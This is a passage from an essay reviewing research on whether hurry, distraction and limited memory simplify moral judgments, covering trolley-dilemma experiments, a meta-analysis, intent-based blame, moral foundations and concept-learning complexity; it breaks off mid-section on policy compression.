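The Wuhan psychologists suggest that the busier students had less attention left to worry about their own responsibility for the death. To test this, they rewrote the dilemmas so that a friend was about to pull the lever and the student only had to decide whether to stop him. Load then made no clear difference. In a second experiment, the person to be sacrificed was a relative, such as a brother stuck in the mouth of a cave. Load raised the rate of sacrifice from 34% to 50%, whether or not the student had to act. The psychologists had expected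 this because they think Chinese norms make such sacrifices praiseworthy, which removes the worry about blame. Their explanation is reasonable, but each group had only about 50 students, so I would want to see the result repeated before trying to explain it.

### Sixty-eight studies together

The results point in both directions, so it is useful to combine them, as Paul Rehren did in a 2024 meta-analysis (a statistical summary of many studies). He looked for experiments in English that used any of the four methods on adults and asked for moral judgments about sacrificial dilemmas. He left out experiments that asked what people would do, including the first study by Białek and De Neys. He ended up with 44 articles reporting 68 studies of 14,003 people.

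Rehren measured each effect as Hedges' g, the difference between two group means in units of standard deviation. A positive g means that people who could think more, or were encouraged to, gave more utilitarian judgments. The combined effect was g = 0.06, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.00 to 0.12. Its p-value of 0.057 is just above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance.

More importantly, the effect is tiny. If 50% of people who were hurried or distracted approved of a sacrifice, an effect of this size would mean that about 53% of people who were not did. Even at the top of the confidence interval, the figure would be about 55%.

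The true average may be smaller still, because journals tend to publish positive results. The results of small studies vary widely by chance, so some should have come out strongly against Greene's theory, but Rehren found almost none that did. One standard correction, trim-and-fill, estimates how many results are missing and adds substitutes. It added 17, and the combined effect fell to −0.02 (95% confidence interval −0.09 to 0.05). Another, PET-PEESE, uses the relationship between studies' precision and their results to estimate what a perfectly precise study would find. It gave −0.11 (−0.20 to −0.02), which would mean that thinking more makes people slightly less utilitarian. But PET-PEESE often corrects too much, so Rehren takes the result to suggest no effect.

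An average near zero could hide a real effect in the cases where the theory predicts one. Greene's supporters would look first at personal dilemmas like the footbridge case. The effect was 0.03 in studies that used only personal dilemmas and 0.05 in those that used only high-conflict personal dilemmas. Neither differs significantly from zero.

Some other groups of studies did show an effect:

- Studies of Europeans: g = 0.15 (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.24)
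- Studies of students: g = 0.15 (0.03 to 0.27)
- Studies with evidence that their method had worked as intended: g = 0.11 (0.01 to 0.21)
- Peer-reviewed studies: g = 0.08 (0.01 to 0.14)
- Studies that combined several methods: g = −0.09 (−0.18 to 0.00)

Rehren knows of no version of the theory that predicts a larger effect in Europeans or students. The result for peer-reviewed studies is what we would expect if journals had rejected studies that didn't find the effect, and the unpublished theses he found showed a slight effect in the opposite direction. The best evidence for Greene comes from the studies whose method had worked, since that is where an effect should appear. But these studies did not differ significantly from the rest, and testing this many groups will probably produce a few significant results by chance.

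A deadline together with an instruction to think fast should interfere with thinking more than either does alone, yet the studies that combined them count against Greene's theory. They include four online experiments, with 2,264 participants in total, that Alejandro Rosas and David Aguilar-Pardo published in 2020. One group had to think fast under time pressure, while the other had to wait and consider the case carefully. All the dilemmas were personal, which should have favoured Greene's theory.

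The studies' results still differ more than chance would explain. Hurry or distraction may therefore change judgments in some settings, perhaps in opposite directions, but nobody has a good account of which settings.

### Replies on the theory's behalf

A defender of the theory might object that the methods don't really interfere with thinking. Rehren replies that the studies would then be no evidence for or against the theory. He gives a similar reply to the objection that many of the studies are poor. He accepts that samples were often small, that almost half the studies did not check whether their method had worked, and that very few registered their plans in advance. But these are the same studies that people cite in the theory's favour. I think both replies show that the theory lacks experimental support, but not that it is false.

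Rehren also excluded experiments in which people judge in a foreign language, because several studies suggest that these work by making people feel more distant from the case rather than by making them think harder. He didn't search for experiments that put people in a good or bad mood, which he accepts is a limitation. He knows of two, and neither clearly supports the theory.

The most serious objection is that sacrificial dilemmas are a poor measure of utilitarian thinking. Rehren finds it persuasive but points out that accepting it would deprive the theory of most of its evidence. The objection does have some merit. When researchers showed five professional philosophers a later set of dilemmas adapted from Greene's, fewer than half of the dilemmas turned out to involve a choice between a utilitarian option and a deontological one.

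Answers to hypothetical dilemmas may also be a poor guide to what people do. Dries Bostyn and colleagues told participants that five mice would get a painful but harmless shock in 20 seconds unless they pressed a button to send it to one mouse instead. With the mice in front of them, 16% let the five be shocked, compared with 34% who said they would when they only read about the mice.

### Separating the two inclinations

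In an ordinary sacrificial dilemma, every answer that counts as more utilitarian also counts as less deontological. If distracted people approve of the sacrifice less often, we can't tell from their answers whether they care less about the number of lives saved or more about not doing harm. In 2013, Paul Conway and Bertram Gawronski adapted a method called process dissociation to separate these two concerns. It adds dilemmas in which acting would do more harm than it prevents. Both concerns count against acting in these dilemmas, so they conflict only when acting would prevent more harm than it does.

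The method assumes that a person follows her utilitarian inclination with probability $U$. When she doesn't, she rejects the harm on deontological grounds with probability $D$. She therefore rejects harm at these rates:

$$P(\text{reject, harm does not pay}) = U + (1-U)D$$

$$P(\text{reject, harm pays}) = (1-U)D$$

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves $U$, and dividing the second rate by $1-U$ gives $D$. Suppose a woman rejects harm in 90% of the cases where it doesn't lead to a better overall outcome and 50% of the cases where it does. Then $U = 0.9 - 0.5 = 0.4$ and $D = 0.5/(1-0.4) \approx 0.83$.

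Her brother also rejects harm in 50% of the cases where it leads to a better outcome, so an ordinary experiment would give them the same score. But he rejects it in only 60% of the cases where it doesn't, which gives him $U = 0.1$ and $D = 0.56$. He is less utilitarian than his sister and also less opposed to harm.

Conway and Gawronski found that remembering a string of characters lowered $U$ among 56 students. Rehren combined 12 studies that used process dissociation, with 2,577 people in all. The effect on $U$ was 0.11 in the direction that Greene predicts, but the confidence interval ran from −0.01 to 0.23 (p = 0.079). He lacked the data to include two other studies, neither of which had reported a significant effect.

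Even a clear fall in $U$ would be hard to interpret. Quinlan and Cohen object that the method doesn't account for mistakes. If someone tries to choose the best outcome and makes an error, the formula treats the error as a weaker utilitarian inclination. Suppose distraction makes the woman in the example answer one case in five by tossing a coin. She now rejects harm in 82% of the cases where it doesn't lead to the better outcome and still in 50% of the cases where it does. Her $U$ falls from 0.4 to 0.32, although she cares about outcomes as much as before.

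Process dissociation also fails to distinguish an objection to harm from a general reluctance to act. Gawronski and other colleagues addressed this in 2017 by adding dilemmas in which a moral norm requires action, such as helping someone in need. Their CNI model estimates how sensitive people are to consequences (C) and to norms (N), and how much they prefer inaction regardless of either (I). In two experiments, cognitive load increased people's preference for inaction but did not make them less sensitive to consequences. In the footbridge case, that preference is easy to mistake for a deontological judgment, because the prohibition on killing also requires doing nothing.

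Nyx Ng, Dillon Luke and Gawronski later used the model to study the effects of thinking harder, in *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms* (2023). In three experiments, with 165, 249 and 503 participants, everyone judged 48 dilemmas. Some had to think about reasons for their answers, while others had to rely on their intuitions. Kara-Yakoubian (2025), in *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas*, reports that those who thought about reasons were more sensitive to norms in all three experiments, but more sensitive to consequences in only one.

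A third group in the last experiment, who had to think about their intuitions, did not become more sensitive to norms. The extra time people spent didn't consistently explain the effect either. Looking for reasons seems to have mattered more than thinking for longer, perhaps because a norm such as "do not lie" is an easy reason to find. Ng and her colleagues did not control which reasons people thought about, so that explanation is only a guess. But if deontological judgments came mainly from a lack of reflection, asking people for reasons should have made them less sensitive to norms.

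### Both answers follow a short rule

Even if the evidence had supported Greene and shown that hurry reliably makes people less willing to approve of pushing the man, it wouldn't by itself have shown that hurry makes their judgments simpler, let alone their values. People in a hurry would be shifting from "save the greater number" towards "do not kill", which is no simpler a rule.

If hurry simplified moral judgments, we would expect more people to apply one of these rules to every case, and so give the same verdict on the switch as on the push. Approval rates for the two cases would then move closer together.

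In the time-pressure experiment by Tinghög and colleagues, approval was higher for the switch case than for the footbridge case by 44 percentage points after a delay and by 41 points under time pressure. In their load experiment, the gap was 61 points for the control group and 58 for the load group. Since everyone judged both cases, at least about 41% of the hurried participants approved of the switch but not the push, a distinction that neither short rule allows.

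A quick feeling of horror at the push might be enough to make that distinction. If so, a pattern that takes many words to state would still be easy to apply. A hurried person also has very little to leave out, because each dilemma fits in a paragraph and the only facts that usually matter are how many people will live and what someone has to do to save them.

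## What else do people drop when attention is short?

Everyday cases often turn on more facts than trolley and lifeboat dilemmas do, so a hurried person has more to overlook. If a waiter spills boiling soup on a customer, it matters how badly he burned her, whether he meant to, how careful he was and whether someone bumped his arm. If people judge more simply when attention is short, some of these facts should stop affecting their verdicts. Psychologists have mostly studied whether people give less weight to intention.

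### Accidents and failed attempts

Psychologists at Northeastern University used a typical pair of stories in *Means to an end* (2025). Two friends are touring a chemical plant, and one of them puts white powder in the other's coffee. In one version, she thinks the powder is sugar, but it is poison and her friend dies. In the other, she thinks it is poison, but it is sugar and her friend is fine. Someone who judges only by outcomes will condemn her for the accidental harm and excuse her for the attempted harm, while someone who judges only by intentions will do the opposite.

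Young children tend to judge acts by their outcomes. Cushman, Sheketoff and colleagues (2013) found that intention first affects which acts children call naughty, and only later how much punishment they think someone deserves. But children's answers also depend on how the question is worded. Nobes, Panagiotaki and Bartholomew (2016) told 169 children and adults the stories from two older experiments. Even the adults judged mainly by outcomes when asked the original question, which was whether the act was acceptable, but children from about the age of five judged mainly by intentions when the question was reworded.

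When adults are busy, they may rely more on outcomes to judge people. Buon and colleagues (2013), in *A non-mentalistic cause-based heuristic in human social evaluations*, showed people animated cartoons in which someone hurts a victim by accident. Adults normally judge the person who caused the harm leniently, but when they had to do a difficult second task, they judged that person harshly and gave more weight to the harm than to the harmless intention. The second task had not made intentions any harder to detect than causes, so the participants apparently still knew that the harm was accidental.

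Martin, Buon and Cushman (2021), in *The Effect of Cognitive Load on Intent‐Based Moral Judgment*, found that adults under cognitive load make moral judgments that resemble young children's in some detail. The load made them judge accidental harms more wrong, but it didn't change how much punishment they recommended or how they judged attempted harms.

That last result is odd if load simply makes intention count for less, because people should then also be more lenient toward the woman who tried to poison her friend, whose intention is the main thing against her. Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Mental states* that only the accidental death creates a conflict. The death provokes condemnation, and it takes effort to hold back because the person meant no harm. A failed attempt involves no such conflict. If they are right, busy people stop treating innocent intentions as an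 excuse but still hold bad intentions against someone.

Patil and Trémolière (2018), in *I think, therefore I forgive*, tried to produce the effect in three experiments, using patterns of dots to remember, time pressure and reminders of death. None of these changed how people judged accidents. The whole project, including separate studies of reasoning ability, had 4,879 participants. The journal version, *Reasoning supports forgiving accidental harms*, describes three studies of individual differences, in which better reasoners judged accidents less harshly. Readers of its summary alone would not learn that the experiments had failed.

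Differences between people are weaker evidence about scarce attention. *Judging accidental harm* (Schwartz, Djeriouat and Trémolière, 2022) also reports that intention matters less to people with an intuitive style of thinking, but such people may differ from deliberative ones in education, upbringing and much else. Ageing tends to reduce working memory, but the evidence on how older people judge accidents is contradictory. Kupfer and colleagues cite studies in which people over 60 condemned accidents more than younger adults did. *Older adults' moral judgments are more influenced by malicious intent* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2024) reports a study in which older adults were more lenient about accidents and harsher about bad intentions.

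A better test is to give the same people more time. In two preregistered experiments, participants judged each case under both time pressure and cognitive load, and then again at their own pace. They seem to have reconsidered their hasty verdicts the second time. In both experiments they became harsher towards people who had meant harm, and in the second they also became more lenient towards people who had caused harm by accident.

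Even a harsh verdict on an accident may not be simple. The woman at the chemical plant should perhaps have checked the powder before she put it in anyone's coffee. Someone who condemns her for carelessness has considered her state of mind, the outcome and what a sensible person would have done, so they haven't ignored a cue. They may still be wrong to condemn her, because people tend to overestimate how predictable an accident was once they know that it happened.

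*Means to an end* also examines how much people still consider intention when they are hurried. In its first experiment, 157 students read the stories at their own pace, so that a deadline could not interfere with their reading. Some then had to answer within two seconds, while the others had to wait ten seconds before answering. The deadline did interfere with thinking, since the hurried students accepted an average of 5.9 out of nine false statements that explain something by a purpose, while the others accepted 4.5. Yet about two-thirds of all the students never judged by its outcome whether an act was permissible.

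Kupfer and colleagues acknowledge that outcomes are not always easier to understand than intentions. Suppose a factory's waste slightly raises the rate of cancer in a town, and a leaked email shows that the manager knew. To understand the harm, a resident has to follow statistics and a chain of causes. The email takes a few seconds to read, so a busy resident may well judge by that.

Load can also make people's judgments depend on an extra fact. In one experiment, 111 adults judged harm within a group and harm between groups. Those with no other task judged the two about equally, while those under load were more lenient when the victim came from the other group. The judgments made under load were more complicated in this case, because they depended on group membership. Ignoring it may take effort, even though "harm is equally bad whoever suffers it" is the shorter rule.

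### Equal shares

Splitting something equally needs only one cue, the number of people. Roch and colleagues (2000), in *Cognitive load and the equality heuristic*, studied small groups that share a scarce resource. They proposed that a person decides how much to take in two stages:

1. She starts from an equal share.
2. If she has attention to spare, she adjusts that amount, usually in her own favour.

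If ten people share 500 litres of water, a person starts from an equal share of 50 litres and may then persuade herself to take 60. Distraction should interfere with the second step, and distracted participants did stay closer to an equal share.

The busy participants had simplified, but mostly by leaving out a reason to take more for themselves. We can't infer that they would also have ignored other people's needs. To test that, we would need a case in which an equal split is unfair, perhaps because one of the ten is ill and needs twice as much water. If people gave her 50 litres when they were busy but 100 when they had time to think, they would have dropped a moral consideration when busy.

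Quick thinking doesn't always lead people to choose equality, either. Studies in the United States and Spain found that people who tend to think intuitively more often chose equal payoffs, but also more often chose whatever put them furthest ahead of the other person. These choices have opposite aims, but both require only comparing two payoffs.

### The values people say they hold

A verdict on one accident is indirect evidence about values. Some researchers have instead asked busy people what matters to them. Many use moral foundations theory, which Jonathan Haidt and Jesse Graham helped to develop, and which sorts moral concerns into five groups:

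- care, which concerns suffering and kindness
- fairness, which concerns justice, rights and cheating
- loyalty to one's family, country or other group
- authority, which concerns respect for leaders and traditions
- purity, which concerns sanctity, self-control and disgust

In a standard questionnaire, people rate how relevant each kind of concern is to deciding whether something is wrong. Researchers call care and fairness the individualizing foundations, because they protect individuals, and the other three the binding foundations, because they hold groups together. In surveys, liberals give high ratings mainly to care and fairness, while conservatives give fairly high ratings to all five.

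Yilmaz and Saribay (2017), in *Activating analytic thinking enhances the value given to individualizing moral foundations*, describe two possible explanations of this difference. One is that everyone has all five intuitions, and liberals make an effort to suppress three of them. If so, liberals who can't make the effort should move towards conservatives. The other is that everyone starts with care and fairness, and conservatives make an effort to build up the rest. In that case, conservatives should move towards liberals when they can't make the effort.

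Wright and Baril (2011), in *The role of cognitive resources in determining our moral intuitions*, tested this with a cognitive load task and with ego depletion (tiring people beforehand, a method whose effect is doubtful). Conservatives gave less weight to loyalty, authority and purity, which made them more like liberals. Of all the experiments on load, this one comes closest to what the argument about limited minds predicts, because people with less capacity seemed to care about fewer kinds of thing.

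*Are we at all liberal at heart?*, by Yılmaz, İşler and Doğruyol, did not replicate this result in two preregistered experiments with 3,275 people in total. The first experiment found no such effect, although the time pressure worked as intended. The researchers suspected that people may have stable, ready-made answers to familiar survey questions, so in the second experiment they added short stories that participants would not have seen before. Time pressure did not change responses to either the questions or the stories. When they combined the two experiments, they found strong evidence against an effect.

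Load and time pressure are different, so this wasn't an exact replication. But an experiment that splits 3,275 people evenly into two groups has an 80% chance of detecting a difference as small as 0.1 standard deviations. If having less time to think made conservatives care much less about loyalty, these experiments would very probably have detected it.

Other psychologists have reported a shift in the opposite political direction. For *Low-Effort Thought Promotes Political Conservatism*, Eidelman, Crandall and colleagues (2012) measured the blood alcohol of people in a bar. Drunker people gave more conservative answers, even after the researchers adjusted for sex, education and how people labelled themselves politically. They found the same shift in further experiments that used cognitive load, time pressure and instructions to think only briefly. In the University of Arkansas' *Using Less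 Effort to Think, Opinions Lean More Conservative*, Eidelman warned that this doesn't mean conservatives think lightly.

These experiments had very small samples. Yilmaz and Saribay repeated two of the experiments in Turkey with far more participants and found no shift. Political conservatism may mean something different in Turkey, but if so, the original finding doesn't apply to limited minds in general.

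*Hierarchy, Dominance, and Deliberation* (Van Berkel, Crandall and colleagues, 2015) reports six studies focused on hierarchy and equality. Again, bar patrons with more alcohol in their blood favoured hierarchy more. Cognitive load raised people's ratings of the authority foundation, whereas Wright and Baril had found that it lowered conservatives' ratings. Instructions to think with little effort raised support for hierarchy and lowered support for equality. The pattern appeared with five ways of impairing thought, so a quirk of one method is less likely to explain it. But the bar study shows only a correlation, and alcohol affects mood and inhibition as well as working memory.

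Even if the shift towards hierarchy is real, hierarchy is no shorter to state than equality. A group of ten people can be ranked in 3,628,800 ways, and someone who defers to rank has to know which ranking is in force, but someone who treats everyone as an equal doesn't need this information. Hierarchy must be easier for some other reason, and Van Berkel and Crandall (2018), in *Conceptual replication of the automaticity of hierarchy*, suggest it is that people learn to like hierarchy before they learn to like equality. A child obeys her parents for years before anyone asks her to think of all citizens as equals. Distracted people may fall back on the values they have practised longest, however complicated those values are.

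Distracted people took closer to an equal share of a common resource in Roch's experiment, but here they expressed less support for equality as a value. This makes it hard to say what load does even to equality. Perhaps it takes less effort to divide something equally within a group than to object to other people's privileges, or one of the findings may be wrong.

PsyPost's *People with higher cognitive ability have weaker moral foundations, new study finds* describes two large samples in which people with higher cognitive ability endorsed moral foundations less strongly. People with higher verbal ability gave especially low ratings to purity. This doesn't support the idea that less able people have fewer values, which might lead us to expect the opposite result. However, the study can't establish whether ability causes weaker foundations, and a low rating may only mean that someone distrusts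 sweeping statements.

### Verdicts without reasons

Cognitive load does seem to affect how people defend a verdict. In Haidt's interviews about harmless taboo violations, some people kept condemning an act after they had run out of reasons, which psychologists call moral dumbfounding. McHugh and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Load Can Reduce Reason-Giving in a Moral Dumbfounding Task*, predicted that people under load would be less able to give reasons, and so would more often be dumbfounded or change their minds.

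In a preregistered study with 1,686 participants, people under cognitive load gave fewer reasons for their moral judgments and were more often dumbfounded, meaning that they stood by a judgment they could not justify. The judgments themselves did not change.

The obvious interpretation is that the reasons never produced the verdict, as Haidt would expect, but a person may also have worked out the view years ago and be unable to reconstruct the argument while busy with something else. Most people who believe that the earth goes round the sun would struggle to prove it during a memory test. In either case, asking distracted people to explain themselves will make their moral outlook seem simpler than it is. Someone who can say only "it's just wrong" may be relying on several considerations that she is too distracted to list.

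### Mistakes that look like new values

Random answers can make it look as if people's preferences have changed, just as they can lower someone's utilitarian score in process dissociation. Suppose that a woman picks the fair option over a selfish one 80% of the time. Under load, she loses track on 40% of the trials and answers at random, which makes her pick the fair option half the time. On the other 60%, she chooses as she always did. Her overall rate is

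$$0.6 \times 0.8 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.68$$

An experimenter who sees the woman's fair choices fall from 80% to 68% might conclude that fairness takes effort and that people are selfish underneath, although her values haven't changed. If a man picks the fair option only 20% of the time, the same lapses would raise his rate to 32%, and the experimenter might conclude that people are fair underneath.

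Olschewski, Rieskamp and Scheibehenne (2018) argue in *Taxing Cognitive Capacities Reduces Choice Consistency Rather Than Preference* that researchers have widely overlooked this possibility. They ran three experiments, on choices between gambles, choices between money now and money later, and games in which the result depends on another player. Each participant made choices with and without an n-back task, which involves watching a stream of items and saying whether each matches the one a fixed number of steps before.

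A simple model shows how to separate mistakes from changed preferences. Let $d$ be how much better the fair option is by the woman's own standards, and let $\theta$ be how consistently she follows those standards. The probability that she picks it is

$$P(\text{fair}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\theta d}}$$

If $d = 1$ and $\theta = 1.39$, she picks the fair option 80% of the time. The rate falls to 68% if load lowers $\theta$ to 0.75, so that she follows the same standards less reliably, or if it lowers $d$ to 0.54, so that she cares less about fairness. We can't tell which has happened from the 68% alone.

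To test whether cognitive load changes what a person wants or only makes her less consistent, we can give her many choices in which fairness costs her different amounts. Suppose she normally chooses the fair option when it costs her less than $10 and the selfish one when it costs more. If load changes what she wants, this switching point will move, perhaps to $6. If load only makes her less consistent, she will still be evenly divided at $10, but she will more often choose the selfish option at $2 and the fair one at $18. In all three of Olschewski and colleagues' experiments, load mainly affected consistency, both in individuals and in groups.

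None of the three was about moral judgment, though the games did involve other people. Still, the finding may help explain why research on risk is contradictory. Some experimenters have found that load makes people more cautious with money, some that it makes them less cautious, and some that it makes no difference. If load mainly adds mistakes, the apparent effect will depend on whether the gambles used make mistakes look cautious or reckless.

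Greater inconsistency is different from simplification. If the woman responded to load by adopting the rule "always be fair", she would pick the fair option every time, and her choices would become easier to predict. Random lapses make her choices harder to predict and weaken the influence of every cue at once. To show that busy people simplify, an experimenter has to find that one cue loses influence while another keeps or gains it.

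Several of the findings about endorsed values fail this test. Suppose people rate equality at 6 and hierarchy at 3 on a seven-point scale. Random answers average 4. If load makes people answer one question in five at random, the rating for equality falls to 5.6 and the rating for hierarchy rises to 3.2. Van Berkel and colleagues found this pattern, which could arise without any change in values. Similarly, if most participants lean liberal, random answers will make the group look more conservative. To rule this out, the researchers would need to show that people who already favour hierarchy favour it more strongly under load.

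Careless answers could also explain some of Wright and Baril's result, since they would lower the ratings of conservatives who rate loyalty highly. But carelessness should lower high ratings of care and fairness too, so it doesn't easily explain a drop in the binding foundations alone. A more serious problem is that larger experiments failed to find the effect.

The research on accidents is somewhat better at ruling out careless answers. Random answers can shrink the difference between two verdicts but can't reverse it, and Buon and colleagues reported a reversal, in which causing harm outweighed having meant no harm. Martin, Buon and Cushman found that verdicts on accidents became harsher but verdicts on attempts didn't become milder, whereas careless answers should move both towards the middle of the scale. The experiments in which people judged twice don't rule out error, because people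 who answered carelessly at first and carefully later would also become harsher about intentional harms and more lenient about accidents.

In testing whether people fall back on a rule of equal shares, the spread of their requests matters more than the average. Careless people would ask for amounts scattered widely above and below an equal share. People following the rule would ask for almost exactly that share, so their requests would cluster more tightly than those of people with time to think.

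### Leaders in a crisis

People in these experiments usually have nothing to lose, whereas political leaders in an international crisis have little time and thousands of lives depend on their decisions. The psychologists Peter Suedfeld and Philip Tetlock studied speeches, letters and telegrams from such crises to see whether leaders think more simply under this pressure.

They scored each passage from 1 to 7 for integrative complexity, which *An attempt to clarify the link between cognitive style and political ideology* defines as the tendency to consider and link multiple perspectives. A minister who says only "we must stand by our ally" gets a 1. He gets about a 3 if he adds that calling up the army may frighten a neighbouring country into attacking. To get a 5, he has to connect the two, for instance by explaining how a partial call-up would reassure the ally without alarming the neighbour.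 The highest scores go to passages that fit such connections into a broader account of the situation.

In a 1977 study, Suedfeld and Tetlock compared crises that ended in war, including the 1914 crisis, with crises that ended peacefully, including the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Leaders' messages were less complex in the crises that led to war. Complexity fell as the 1914 crisis approached its climax but rose in 1962, even though the leaders were under great pressure and feared a nuclear war. So danger and lack of time don't always make leaders' messages simpler.

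The difference between the two crises also doesn't show that simple thinking leads to war, because the decision to fight could have produced the simple messages. A government that has already decided to fight has less reason to discuss the other side's point of view and more reason to issue blunt demands. These explanations are very hard to separate with only a handful of crises, since 1914 and 1962 also differed in their alliances, weapons and leaders.

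Public statements are also an imperfect record of thought. Advisers draft many of them, and a leader may simplify a message so that an enemy can't misread it. President Kennedy spent days discussing options with advisers before he announced the naval blockade of Cuba on television. A coder with only the broadcast would know much less about his thinking than one who also had recordings of the meetings.

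By design, a passage's score does not depend on which values it expresses. A careful plan for conquering a neighbour that ties together its risks and benefits can score higher than a sincere plea for peace. A low score also does not mean that a leader has few values. He may care about his soldiers, his allies and his country's reputation, but mention only his allies because time is short or because the other concerns seem to support the same decision.

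## Do limited learners end up with short rules?

People in experiments on hurry and distraction have already learned their moral rules, and the experiments only make those rules harder to use. A shortage of time, attention or memory could have a larger effect while people are still learning. A child has to use a limited number of scoldings, examples and explanations to work out when to tell the truth. If short rules are easier to learn than long ones, she may end up with a short one.

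The clearest evidence comes from non-moral tasks in which people learn to recognise cartoon amoebas or to press the right key for a picture. The rules in these tasks are simple enough that researchers can calculate exactly how complex each one is.

### The length of the shortest description

Feldman (2000), in *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning*, tested whether a category is harder to learn when its shortest logical description is longer. The categories depended on yes-or-no features joined by "and", "or" and "not", and he measured a category's length by counting how many times its shortest formula mentions a feature. For example, "a doctor's answer is right if it is frank" has length 1. "An answer is right if it is frank and the patient wants to know, or guarded and the patient doesn't" has length 4, because it mentions frankness twice and the patient's wishes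 twice.

Feldman started from a 1961 study by Roger Shepard, Carl Hovland and Herbert Jenkins. Three yes-or-no features give eight possible objects, and every category of four objects belongs to one of six types. Type I depends on a single feature. In type VI, changing any one feature moves an object into or out of the category. Shepard and his colleagues found that people learn type I most easily, then type II, then types III, IV and V, which are about equally hard, and finally type VI. Feldman calculated rule lengths of 1, 4, 6, 6, 6 and 10 for types I to VI, which fit this order.

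He then tested 41 types of category on 215 people. They had to learn to recognise species of amoeba, which differed in the shape, size, shading and number of their nuclei. For each species, people saw all the examples and non-examples on one screen for 10 to 20 seconds, and then had to classify every amoeba one at a time. Accuracy fell steadily as the shortest formula for a category got longer.

People also did better when the species name was given to the smaller group of amoebas. If this holds for morality, a short list of forbidden acts should be easier to learn than the same rule stated as a long list of permitted acts. Together, formula length and this labelling effect explained about half of the variation in accuracy. Feldman attributed the other half to unknown strategies and ways of processing the examples.

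Finding the shortest formula can take an enormous amount of computation, so Feldman used approximate methods, which sometimes missed a shorter one. His formula for type III amounts to "small nuclei that are not both square and dark, or ones that are large, round and dark", which uses six feature words. But "small and pale, or round and dark" picks out the same amoebas with only four.

| Type | Feldman's length | Shortest length | How hard people find it |
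|---|---|---|---|
| I | 1 | 1 | Easiest |
| II | 4 | 4 | Second easiest |
| III | 6 | 4 | About as hard as IV and V |
| IV | 6 | 5 | About as hard as III and V |
| V | 6 | 6 | About as hard as III and IV |
| VI | 10 | 10 | Hardest |

Vigo (2006), in *A Note on the Complexity of Boolean Concepts*, pointed out that the shorter formulas no longer predict the order of difficulty. In these formulas, type III is as short as type II, but people find it harder. One possible reason is that type II depends on only two features, so a learner can ignore the third, whereas type III depends on all three. If so, how hard a rule is to learn depends on the number of cues it uses as well as its length. Vigo (2009), in *Categorical invariance and structural complexity in human concept learning*, proposed a different measure, based on how much a category stays the same when one feature of its members changes.

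The choice of "and", "or" and "not" is also somewhat arbitrary. If we add a symbol for "one or the other but not both", the length of type II falls from 4 to 2 and type VI from 10 to 3. Type VI is then shorter than type III, although people find type VI the hardest of all. Ngo's remark that a value's length depends on the concepts a person already has therefore also applies to rules about amoebas. A doctor who has learned to think "match the patient's wishes" can hold the rule about frank and guarded answers as a single idea.

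These disputes are about how to measure length, and the broader finding has some support from studies of other categories. Fass and Feldman (2002), in *Categorization Under Complexity*, used the principle of minimum description length, which scores a rule by its own length plus the length of whatever it leaves unexplained, such as a list of exceptions. The principle predicted people's performance well for two-dimensional categories, including very irregular ones. Chater (2000), in *The logic of human learning*, called the original result important but asked how far it applies outside its restricted domain. Moral categories are much messier, since people disagree about which acts are cruel, and cruelty comes in degrees.

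### Remembered cases instead of a rule

A learner who finds a rule hard to work out can remember individual cases and judge each new one by its resemblance to them, rather than settle for a shorter rule. *The Simplicity Principle in Human Concept Learning* notes that most contemporary theories of concept learning describe learners this way, and argues that these theories give too little weight to people's preference for simple categories.

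Suppose a teacher has dealt with two cases of plagiarism. She gave 2 penalty points to a student who copied a paragraph without knowing the rules, and 10 to a student who bought an essay. A new case is much more like the first, with a similarity of 0.9, than the second, with a similarity of 0.1. If she weights each past penalty by its similarity to the new case, she arrives at

$$\frac{0.9 \times 2 + 0.1 \times 10}{0.9 + 0.1} = 2.8$$

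She never has to decide what makes plagiarism serious. She could instead work out how much each feature matters, such as the amount copied and whether the student knew the rules, and add up the points. This is harder while she is learning, because she has to compare several cases and track several features at once.

Hoffmann, von Helversen and Rieskamp (2013), in *Deliberation's Blindsight*, tested whether cognitive load moves people from adding up features to comparing cases. They asked 90 people to estimate how many small creatures comic figures could catch. The figures differed in five features, such as spiky hair or dreadlocks. Everyone practised on 16 figures and saw the right answer after each guess. During practice, one group had no other task, while the others had to remember two or four letters. Everyone then judged 32 figures, half of them new, with no letters to remember and no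 feedback.

The right answers came from multiplying the effects of the features, so a rule that added them worked badly. Load improved accuracy on the new figures. The typical error was 12.9 creatures for people who had practised without load, 10.6 for those who had remembered two letters and 9.3 for those who had remembered four.

Hoffmann and colleagues then checked which model best matched each person's answers:

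| Best match | No letters | Two letters | Four letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding up features | 43% | 17% | 7% |
| Similarity to remembered figures | 43% | 66% | 60% |
| Neither, only the person's average guess | 13% | 17% | 33% |

Two letters were enough to increase reliance on remembered figures. Four letters didn't increase it further, but a third of that group matched neither strategy, and the researchers left them out of the comparison between the two. The evidence that load discourages adding up features is therefore stronger than the evidence that reliance on memory keeps rising as the load gets heavier.

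In a second experiment, 60 people judged figures for which adding up the features gave the right answer. The share who relied on similarity rose from 30% without load to 47% with four letters, but the rise could be due to chance (p = 0.061). Feedback during practice rewarded adding up the features, which may have kept more people using that strategy. People who relied on similarity made larger errors on new figures.

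A person who adds up five features needs six numbers, one weight for each feature and a starting number. A person who compares a new figure with all 16 she has practised on needs 96 pieces of information, because each of the 16 has five features and a score. In the first experiment, a shortage of working memory led people to rely on comparison, which takes much longer to state. They could do this because they had plenty of long-term memory.

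*Pillars of judgment* (Hoffmann, 2014), a doctoral thesis that includes these experiments, also reports that working memory better predicted how well people did when the task called for a rule. Episodic memory, or memory for particular past events, was more closely linked to success when the task called for judging by similarity, and people with better episodic memory were more likely to choose that strategy. Someone with a poor memory for events might therefore prefer a rule even if her working memory is no better than average.

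Psychologists still disagree about whether comparing cases takes less working memory. The type of load may matter, because remembering letters occupies verbal memory, whereas people compare figures by how they look. Other researchers have found that a visual load interferes with learning by similarity. A distracted teacher might rely on old cases if she is listening to a colleague, but less if she is watching a playground.

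### Policy compression

Researchers can also measure how much a choice depends on the situation, whether the person chooses by a rule or from memory. In Lai and Gershman (2024), *Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression*, the authors test a theory of this kind that grew out of work by Naftali Tishby and his collaborators. A policy is the full pattern of what an agent does in each situation. To compress a policy is to make it depend less on the situation. The theory assumes that agents earn as much as they can on average, within a limit on how much information about the situation their choices can use:

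$$\max \sum_s p(s) \sum_a p(a|s)\, Q(s,a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad I(S;A) \le C$$

The symbols have these meanings:

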